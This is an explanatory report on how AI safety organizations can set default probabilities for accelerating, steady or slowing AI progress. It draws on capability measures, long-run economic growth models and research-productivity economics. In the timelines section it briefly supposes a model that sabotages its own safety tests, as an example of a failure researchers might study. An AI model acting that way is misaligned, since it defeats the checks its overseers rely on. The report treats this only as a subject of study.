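# Planning for Faster, Steady or Slower AI Progress: How Safety Organizations Can Choose a Default

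## What it means to plan by default for acceleration, steady progress or slowdown

AI safety organizations try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. They may run experiments on models, test new models for dangerous abilities, advise governments, or fund others to do these things. Most of this work takes months or years to have an effect, and AI changes in the meantime. If a group starts a two-year project in early 2027, models will have changed by the time it finishes. How much they change depends on how fast AI improves, which nobody knows in advance.

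A safety organization has to decide how long its grants run, whom it hires and what those people study, and each choice depends on an assumption about how fast AI will progress. A three-year grant to study one family of models makes sense only if the lessons will still apply in the third year. If they probably won't, six-month grants make more sense. So an organization that has never discussed the speed of AI progress still has a default, often one that suited conditions when someone wrote its grant template.

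Waiting for certainty doesn't help much. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that we will probably remain unsure when AI will transform the world until the transformation is under way, when only blunt, hurried responses remain. The speed of AI progress is somewhat easier to judge, since new measurements arrive every few months, but an organization making a five-year commitment today can't base it on measurements that haven't arrived yet.

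### The default prior

A trajectory is how the speed of AI progress changes over the planning period. Three trajectories are enough for most planning. Acceleration means that progress on a stated measure gets faster over time, steady progress means that the measure continues its recent trend, and slowdown means that progress falls below that trend. The extreme case of slowdown is a stall, with almost no progress for a year or more. An organization's default prior is the set of probabilities it gives to these trajectories before it looks at the newest evidence. It plans by those probabilities unless it has reason to change them.

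The prior about speed has to be a set of probabilities, because a single pick such as "we assume acceleration" discards too much information. Ord illustrates the problem for arrival dates with forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's estimates imply a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later. Somebody who plans only for the most likely term will be wrong about two times in three, with no hedge against an early arrival and no way to take advantage of a late one.

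A forecast differs from a default. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the information available, including the newest. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, moved from a default to a forecast in January 2026. Cotra started with the trend in the length of software task that models could complete half the time. That length had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Progress seemed faster in recent models, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, even that looked much too low. One new model already had an estimate of about 12 hours, though with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The trend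 was a reasonable starting point, but an organization that had built its whole year on "under 20 hours" would have needed a new plan by spring.

The prior also differs from a worst-case assumption, which prepares for the most damaging trajectory however unlikely it is. There are good reasons to prepare more for dangerous possibilities than their probability alone suggests, and Ord recommends that governments do so for an early arrival of transformative AI. But that extra weight belongs in a later step. An organization that inflates the probability of acceleration because acceleration is dangerous, and then spends extra money preparing for it for the same reason, counts the danger twice.

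Goals are easier to distinguish from forecasts in theory than in practice. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos define goals as what you would like to have happen. A group that campaigns for slower AI development wants a slowdown, but that isn't evidence that a slowdown will happen. Ord compares officials who choose whichever credible timeline they like to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

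Few organizations publish their defaults. One partial example is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. The paper assumes, among other things, that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way, that timelines remain uncertain, that automated research could set off accelerating growth, and that capabilities won't jump abruptly without a jump in computing or research effort. It looks about five years ahead and aims for an "anytime" approach, meaning one that developers could put into practice at any point. It also considers what happens if its assumptions are wrong. If progress stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but so does the danger it addresses. If a new way of building AI replaces the current one, many of the plans no longer fit. The paper doesn't give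 a probability for acceleration, which an organization needs when dividing a budget. Government scenario sets, such as *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), also omit probabilities, in their case deliberately.

### Level, rate and change of rate

Arguments about the speed of AI often mix up three quantities. The level is how capable the best models are on a given date. The rate is how much the level rises in a year. The change of rate is how much that yearly rise grows or shrinks, and it distinguishes the three trajectories. The table below uses an invented index that stands at 100 today and rose by 15 points over the past year. Each cell gives the level, with that year's gain in brackets.

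| Year | Slowdown | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 (+10) | 115 (+15) | 120 (+20) |
| 2 | 115 (+5) | 130 (+15) | 145 (+25) |
| 3 | 115 (0) | 145 (+15) | 175 (+30) |

Models in the slowdown column still set records for two years before stalling in year three, so a record-breaking release does not rule out a slowdown. Neighbouring columns are five points apart after one year, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide, and 30 points apart after three. For much of that period, an organization has to rely on its prior because it can't yet tell from the data which column it is in.

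"The recent trend" means little until the organization writes down where the trend begins, because the starting date can determine whether the same data show acceleration or steady progress. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, described in the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. That is acceleration over the whole period, but somebody who starts counting in mid-2024 could equally call it steady progress at 15 points a year. For them, a return to 8 would be a slowdown, even though 8 was normal in 2023.

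In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, as measured by the company's internal version of the index. If the new pace holds, the next few years would be steady progress at a faster rate, and only a further increase would count as acceleration.

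### Steady on which measure?

Cotra's forecast uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to do a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.

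Suppose the horizon is 8 hours today and doubles every four months, the pace that Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, gives for METR's original plot. After *t* months the horizon in hours is

h(t) = 8 × 2^(t/4)

which gives 16 hours after four months, 32 after eight and 64 after a year. The gains are 8, 16 and 32 hours, so in hours progress is accelerating. Now take the logarithm to base 2. It starts at 3 and rises by exactly 1 every four months, which is as steady as progress gets. The models and the tests are the same in both descriptions.

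The usual convention, and a sensible one, is to call progress steady when its doubling time is constant and accelerating when its doubling time shrinks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) follows this convention. It fits curves to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in its analysis means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

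It is doubtful that either scale measures capability itself. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that the gently rising index and the explosive time-horizon chart show essentially the same trend, with the axis stretched. Lewis finds that each gain of about six percentage points on METR's tasks goes with a doubling of the time horizon, so a series of models whose scores rise in a straight line will show exponential growth in hours. Taking the hours literally would also imply, oddly, that the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes by METR's estimate) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes, however, that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can handle tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much.

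The logarithmic scale also distorts the apparent pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved at an even pace would appear to advance quickly through the easier range and then slow down.

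An organization can plan without settling any of this if it picks a measure close to the decision it has to make. A team that builds tests the way METR does pays experts to complete each task, so its cost per task rises with the hours they work. If its tasks have to keep up with a horizon that doubles every four months, timing each one will cost eight times as much after a year, and "steady progress" will mean a budget crisis. A team that advises a labour ministry cares more about which jobs models can do, and neither scale tracks that well.

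Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are also easier to trust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but its slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, which ErnestScribbler could not test for.

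A third measure is effective compute, which is the computing used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A Google DeepMind paper cites estimates that training compute for the largest models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Halving every eight months is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year, so together the estimates imply that effective compute grew roughly elevenfold a year. Steady progress on this measure would mean growth by the same factor every year, but the measure does not show how much capability each increase adds.

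### Timelines and trajectories

A timeline is the date at which AI reaches a stated level. People in AI safety talk about timelines far more than about trajectories, but different trajectories can have the same timeline. For example, the invented index, which starts at 100, could reach 160 at the end of year four by either of two paths. The early path has year-end values of 130, 145, 155 and 160, and the late path has 105, 115, 130 and 160.

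Suppose a research team can study some failure, such as a model that sabotages its own safety tests, only in models that score at least 130. On the early path, the team has three years before the index reaches 160. On the late path, it has one year, during which half of the four-year gain occurs. The paths also suggest different fifth years, because progress is becoming very slow on the early path, while the late path has just gained 30 points and may gain more.

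People can also agree about the speed of progress and still disagree about dates. Two colleagues may both expect 15 points a year but give dates three years apart, because one thinks the dangerous level is 145 and the other thinks it is 190. Ord notes that people use terms such as "AGI" differently, which makes their timelines hard to compare. An organization that polls its staff only for dates will probably record some disagreements about definitions as disagreements about progress.

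### Slowdowns that people choose

Progress can slow because developers run short of chips, electricity, data, money or good ideas, or because people decide to slow it. Both kinds of slowdown would look alike on a chart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists both among the ways that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build ever better successors, might not arrive so soon: other people could stop the labs, the labs could choose to stop, or they could hit bottlenecks.

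A slowdown caused by a technical limit calls for a different plan from one caused by a pause. Google DeepMind reasons that if progress hits a wall, the danger fades as progress does. This holds for a technical limit that arrives before models become dangerous, but not for a pause, because developers who have paused can still go faster. A change of government or a rival's launch could end the pause within weeks, so it may leave little time for research. Checking that everyone keeps to the pause also becomes a separate task.

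Some cases fall in between. One of Ord's examples of how the world might change by 2035 is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that cuts the West off from its largest source of chips. The invasion would be a human decision, but no AI company could reverse it. For planning, it probably matters more who could end a slowdown, and how quickly, than whether its cause was technical or political.

### An invented organization and its decisions

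From here on, this report uses the example of an invented AI safety organization with 20 staff and a budget of 10 million dollars a year. It does technical research, tests models, advises governments and makes grants to outside researchers. It spends about half of its money on its own staff and the rest on grants and computing.

Its decisions differ most in their lead time, the time between starting an activity and its having an effect.

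| Decision | Lead time (invented) |
|---|---|
| Which newly released models to test | 1 month |
| Which government consultations to answer | 3 months |
| Whether to hire another senior researcher | 9 months |
| Which research agenda to start | 18 months |
| Whether outside grants run for one year or three | 1 to 3 years |
| Whether to start a training programme for new researchers | 3 years |
| Whether to pay for PhD students | 5 years |

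Some real projects have lead times as long as those at the bottom. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, counting from planning it to a year or more after publication. MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, make a similar point about outreach to students, which seems worth much less if transformative AI comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. A project with a long lead time can still be worth doing. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of its expected value if that risk is the only one considered.

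How much the default matters depends on how far ahead a decision looks. Suppose again that the time horizon starts at 8 hours, and that it doubles every eight months under slowdown, every four under steady progress and every three under acceleration. After one month it is between 9 and 10 hours in every case, so the team that tests new models can ignore the choice of default. After 18 months it is about 38 hours under slowdown, 181 under steady progress and 512 under acceleration. A research agenda designed for week-long tasks would suit slowdown but be badly out of date in the other two cases. After five years, even steady progress gives about 260,000 hours, or 130 years of full-time work for one person. No test could measure that, so the organization will need another way to describe what fast progress would look like when it decides about PhD students.

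## Taking a base rate from the long history of economic growth

A default prior needs a source other than this year's measurements. Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. AI has few past cases to draw on. METR's time horizons, for example, go back only to 2019. Some researchers therefore use the growth of the whole economy, which they can trace very roughly over about 12,000 years.

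The base rate depends heavily on how far back planners look. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, so anyone who starts there will expect steady growth. Over the longer period, growth has sped up enormously. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). This is superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

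### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) explains the speed-up with a feedback loop. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Better technology raises output, and for most of history the extra output fed more people, who invented more.

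The model has two assumptions. The first is that technology grows at a rate proportional to population, because more people means more inventors. The second is that population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence, so its growth rate is proportional to that of technology. Together, they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. Some of the estimates Kremer collected are below.

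| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, world population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, so the two rose roughly in proportion. But the growth rate didn't rise steadily. It was lower after AD 1 than it had been a thousand years earlier, and it stopped rising after 1960. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with more people at the start had faster technological change. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on the single history of world population growth.

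### How a growth rate reaches infinity

Roodman writes the relation in a more general form. If *y* is the size of the economy, then

growth rate = s × y^B

where *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. With B = 0 there is no feedback and growth is exponential. B = 1 is Kremer's case, where doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. At B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate, the economy has to become about 3.5 times larger before its growth rate doubles.

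Any B above 0 has a strange consequence, which a few lines of algebra show. Call the growth rate *g*. Since g is proportional to y^B, its own percentage rate of increase is B times that of y, or B × g. So g rises by B × g² a year. The solution is

1/g(t) = 1/g(0) − B × t

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t = 1/(B × g(0)). At that moment the growth rate is infinite, and so is output. The time to the blow-up is therefore 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. At 3% growth this gives:

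| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth after 3 years | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Growth after 10 years | 3.0% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Growth after 30 years | 3.0% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Blow-up | never | 61 years | 33 years |

With B = 0.55, the growth rate takes 30 years to rise from 3% to 6%, another 15 to reach 12%, and under eight more to reach 24%, so most of the increase comes at the end.

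No real economy can become infinite, and Roodman doesn't suggest that one will. A singularity usually means that an equation is being used outside the range where it works. In this equation, for instance, each invention takes effect everywhere at once, but real inventions take time to spread. Sunlight and raw materials also limit growth. When Roodman gave a simulated economy natural resources that economic activity depletes, it exploded as before and then collapsed. Roodman concludes that if the old pattern continued, growth would become very fast or the system would break down.

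### Roodman's fit, and why it gives 2047

History doesn't follow a smooth curve, so Roodman's full model adds a constant rate of depreciation and a random shock at every instant. Each shock affects later growth, so the same starting point can lead to very different histories. If a plague delays an invention by a century, for example, it also delays whatever people would have built on that invention. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a plain-language companion to the paper, reports 20 simulated runs starting in 10,000 BCE. In one run the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE.

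The data run from 10,000 BCE, when world output is put at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it is $73.6 trillion. The first figure is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard allowance for subsistence. Before 1500, Roodman has anchor values for income per person only at AD 1 and AD 1000, and he fills in the rest by assuming that it moved with population.

The model fits this series well, with actual output staying mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The estimate of B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so B = 0 looks very unlikely if the data are right. Starting from 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69. That probability is so small mostly because the calculation includes little of the real uncertainty.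 It allows for random shocks, but it treats the best-fit parameters as exact and leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

The simple formula gave 61 years, which would put the blow-up around 2080, while Roodman's model puts it around 2047. The two answers differ mainly because the formula uses the economy's actual growth rate, but Roodman's model works out the rate from the level of output, using a relation estimated over 12,000 years. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, a blow-up 28 years after 2019 requires growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. Actual growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged about 3.6%, so Roodman's model starts its projection as if the economy were already growing nearly twice as fast as it was. The formula puts the blow-up at about 2069 if growth is 3.6%, and at about 2092 if growth is 2.5%, the upper end of the conventional forecast that Roodman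 set out to test.

The predicted date also moves as new data arrive. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, 31 years away. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047, still about 28 years away. We should expect this if growth stays roughly constant while the model keeps predicting that it will rise.

Other versions of the data give 2041 or 2060. Using population alone gives 2175, and using output per person gives a typical history that explodes before 6600 BCE, a clear sign that the equation doesn't describe income per person. Even the main fit misses systematically. When Roodman predicted output at each date using only earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. Random shocks should not cluster like this. The industrial revolution seems to have been a sharper break with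 the past than the equation allows, and recent growth has been slower than it predicts.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

If the industrial revolution was a break, history may be a series of separate eras, each with its own steady growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits this kind of model to two million years of world output. Hanson's preferred version, revised in 2000, has three such eras.

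| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Hanson treats the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as an even earlier mode. That gives three jumps in speed, each by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

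The timing is much less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next mode should arrive in 2072. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. This fit got the doubling time of the industrial mode almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but dated that mode's takeover to 2060, some 40 years later than the fit to the full data. Hanson concludes that the timing estimates are less reliable than the estimates of growth rates.

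Hanson's model is based on only three jumps, one of which concerns animal brains. It also implies that when industry overtakes farming, growth should be midway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year around 2020. Actual growth was well below that. Hanson's and Roodman's models describe the shape of history differently, but both predicted faster growth in the early 21st century than actually occurred.

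A planner doesn't have to choose between the two accounts to answer someone who says that growth has always been steady and that only overwhelming evidence should make us expect a change. Either account is enough. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky thinks that if better data ruled out smooth acceleration, the case for another speed-up would be somewhat weaker, but a world that has already changed growth modes could do so again.

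### How good are the early data?

Both models depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the sources to test what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. He found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates are better grounded, and they fit the hypothesis slightly worse. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well.

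Roodman had checked whether errors in the early figures change the result by raising or lowering every figure according to how uncertain it is. The explosion year only moved between 2043 and 2050. But this check moves all the figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover the case that worries Garfinkel, where the estimate for one date is much too high and the estimate for another much too low, and the growth between them is largely a result of those errors.

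Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Garfinkel that if we throw out bad data, we should become more uncertain and mostly return to what we believed before seeing it. He thinks gradual acceleration is the more natural starting point, because a model with three separate eras needs more parameters and still fits the period after 1500 badly. He also points out that growth must have sped up at some point before industry. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, which is far too much. But if the estimate for AD 1 is wrong and output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100 times. Kremer's figures show population rising about 40-fold over those 10,000 years, so the evidence for a speed-up before 1500 would then nearly disappear. Christiano accepted that this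 part of the record may be too noisy to use.

Garfinkel favours a one-off transition largely because of how economic historians describe the period. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, moved goods no faster than wind or horses allowed, and did almost no organized research. All of this changed within a few centuries. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden break harder to explain, because one must also explain why they all changed together. Garfinkel answered that the causes probably weren't independent. In one account, expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England happened to have cheap coal to run them.

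Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model. But in the equation, output reaches infinity in finite time for any B above 0, so evidence against 1 isn't evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above 0 is the more important question. His own regression on population data up to 1700 put B between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, which would mean no feedback, and its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. The data before 1700 therefore can't show whether B is positive. Most of the evidence that it is comes from the last few centuries, when both sides agree growth sped up greatly.

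### The break since about 1960

The argument over ancient data matters less now that one link in the feedback loop has failed. Extra output used to mean more surviving children, but as countries became richer, people chose to have fewer. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the figures Roodman uses. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, while output per person has kept rising.

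This undermines the practice of extending the old curve forward, but it doesn't refute Kremer's account of earlier history. Kremer showed that a version of the same model predicts that population growth will eventually fall if people with high incomes have fewer children. Roodman's equation takes output as its only variable, so it can't reflect that higher output no longer leads to more people, and it still predicts faster growth each time the economy gets larger.

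Growth hasn't risen with population since 1960, probably because new ideas also became harder to find. It took a growing number of researchers just to keep technology improving at a constant rate. Models that include this effect can explain both the long acceleration, when output still drove population, and the steady growth that followed. They seem a better guide to the next few decades than Roodman's equation, as long as the loop stays broken.

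Roodman gives two reasons not to dismiss the older pattern. First, no simple theory explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for so long, and the standard models get steady growth only by assuming it. Second, earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention, so the past 60 years could be a pause. Both points are fair, but something would have to end the pause, and the growth curve can't be used to predict when that will happen. Roodman's most plausible candidate is AI, which could restore the missing link if output could buy more artificial researchers, as it once fed more people. The growth record gives some idea of how powerful such a loop can be once it is running, but whether AI will start one has to be judged from evidence about AI.

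### What a planner can take from this

Economic history gives a crude but usable base rate for large accelerations in growth. World output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, which is between 15 and 16 doublings. Growth accelerated greatly twice in that time, with the shifts to farming and to industry. That is about one acceleration for every eight doublings, or a 13% chance in each doubling. At 3% growth, output doubles in 23 years, so the chance of another such acceleration is about 15% over 30 years and a little under 2% over three years. This method slightly overstates the chance, because the count starts shortly before farming began. Including the earlier doublings that Hanson assigns to hunting lowers the 30-year figure to about 10%.

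The estimate depends heavily on the choice to count in doublings rather than years. Counted in years, two changes in 12,000 years would give a chance of only 0.5% over 30 years. Christiano argues for counting in doublings, which seems right because new ways of growing come from people and resources, and a modern decade contains far more of both than an ancient century did. But two events can't show which method is correct. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than somewhere around 10% over a few decades, before considering anything specific to AI. That is still high enough that another acceleration shouldn't be treated as absurd.

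The long-run growth record is almost no use for forecasting over three years. Even if Roodman's equation were exactly right, growth would rise from 3% to less than 3.2% in that time, and ordinary recessions and recoveries would hide the difference. World output is also a different quantity from AI capability. The best models began gaining points on Epoch AI's index nearly twice as fast after April 2024, but the world economy showed no similar jump. AI progress could speed up or slow down several times before anyone saw it in output figures.

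The invented organization with 20 staff makes no commitment longer than five years, and over five years growth would rise only from 3% to 3.3% under the equation. None of its decisions should depend on a difference that small. The organization can still use the growth record, more narrowly, to argue about its prior. If a colleague gives acceleration a 1% chance because economies always grow steadily, they are using only the past century or two as their reference class. The longer record is a good reason to choose a higher probability, but how much higher has to depend on evidence about AI.

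The easiest way to misuse this history is to read a date off the curve. The best-known example is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), whose predicted date has just passed. It fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of population estimates and found that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also didn't believe the explosion would happen, according to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). *Doomsday* suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would hold population down.

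The curve's failure was clear well before November, because population growth was already falling by the 1970s, when the equation required it to keep rising. Planners can check any forecast of this kind the same way, by comparing the growth rate that the curve requires today with the actual rate. Roodman's curve required about 6.5% in 2019 and the world grew at about half that rate, which is already evidence against a plan that depends on 2047.

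The growth curve can't be used to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. It predicts explosive growth by mid-century only if the feedback loop is running, and the loop hasn't been running since the 1960s. Advanced AI would have to arrive before the curve could apply again, so it is circular to argue that AI must arrive by mid-century because the curve predicts an explosion by then and only AI could cause it. An organization may also count the same evidence twice if it raises its probability of acceleration because of Roodman's date and raises it again because AI forecasters give similar dates, since some of those forecasters have read Roodman.

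## Allowing for the rising cost of new ideas

US research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen slightly. Each researcher therefore adds far less to growth than before. But technology can keep improving at a steady rate as ideas become harder to find, provided research effort grows fast enough to make up for this. Falling research productivity is therefore not enough reason on its own for an organization to assume by default that AI progress will slow.

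### How economists measure the cost of ideas

The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2% a year and it now takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

Many growth models assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever. Bloom and colleagues test that assumption. Few industries publish a count of their researchers, so the study divides research spending by the average earnings of male graduates. If a graduate earns $100,000, a budget of $10 million counts as 100 effective researchers, even if some of it paid for equipment. This also adjusts for talent, since a less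 able recruit earns less and so adds less to the count.

Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously. Over the same period, the research effort of the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would have become 18 times faster, and the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014. The growth rate didn't change, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year.

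| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Breast cancer survival, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |
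| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

Cotton is the only field in the study's estimates where research productivity did not fall, and only when the count includes research on pesticides and herbicides. Cancer research productivity followed a less simple path than the table suggests, rising from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006. Ideas in a field may therefore get easier to find before they get harder.

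Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity across the whole economy has halved about every 13 years. They measure output here by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. TFP includes gains from new technologies, such as electricity after steam, so inventing new technologies has not been enough to offset the fall in research productivity within each field.

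### The idea-production law

The theory behind these results fits in one line:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. *S* is research effort. The constant α (alpha) converts effort into growth. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and if it is 0.8, the rate rises by only 74%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves, and is 0 if they don't get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mostly set λ to 1, and they report that their main results also hold when it is 0.75.

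The long-run growth rate follows from asking when growth can be constant. The right-hand side then has to be constant as well. As effort grows, S^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of *S*. As the technology improves, A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of *A*. The two cancel out only when

long-run growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.4 and research effort grows by 20% a year (all three numbers are invented). The technology then grows by 0.8 × 20% / 0.4, or 40% a year. If it grows faster than that, growth slows back toward 40% because new ideas get harder to find faster than the increase in effort can offset, and if it grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth picks up.

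The returns to research, *r*, is the number of times the technology level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It equals λ/β, which is 2 in the example. Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β, with λ set to 1, imply an *r* of about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the US economy.

### When costlier ideas slow progress

In the invented example, new ideas get harder to find every year, but the technology still grows by 40% a year indefinitely as long as research effort keeps growing by 20% a year. If growth in research effort falls to 10% a year, the technology's growth rate gradually falls to 20%. It is about 37% after one year and 30% after five.

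An organization that tracks AI research should therefore watch the percentage growth of effort, because a rising total can be misleading. If a company spends $10 billion on research this year and raises its annual spending by $10 billion every year, its spending grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. Under the law, this falling growth rate points to a slowdown in progress, even though spending reaches a new high every year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research may have contributed to the weak productivity growth of the early 21st century.

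The law also shows how quickly progress would slow if effort stopped growing. If the technology had been on its long-run path until then, its growth rate *t* years later would be the old rate divided by (1 + λ × *g* × *t*), where *g* is the rate at which effort used to grow. The table gives the results for λ = 1.

| Years after the freeze | Effort had doubled every 14 years | Every 3.5 years | Every year |
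|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of old speed | 83% | 59% |
| 3 | 87% | 63% | 32% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 22% |

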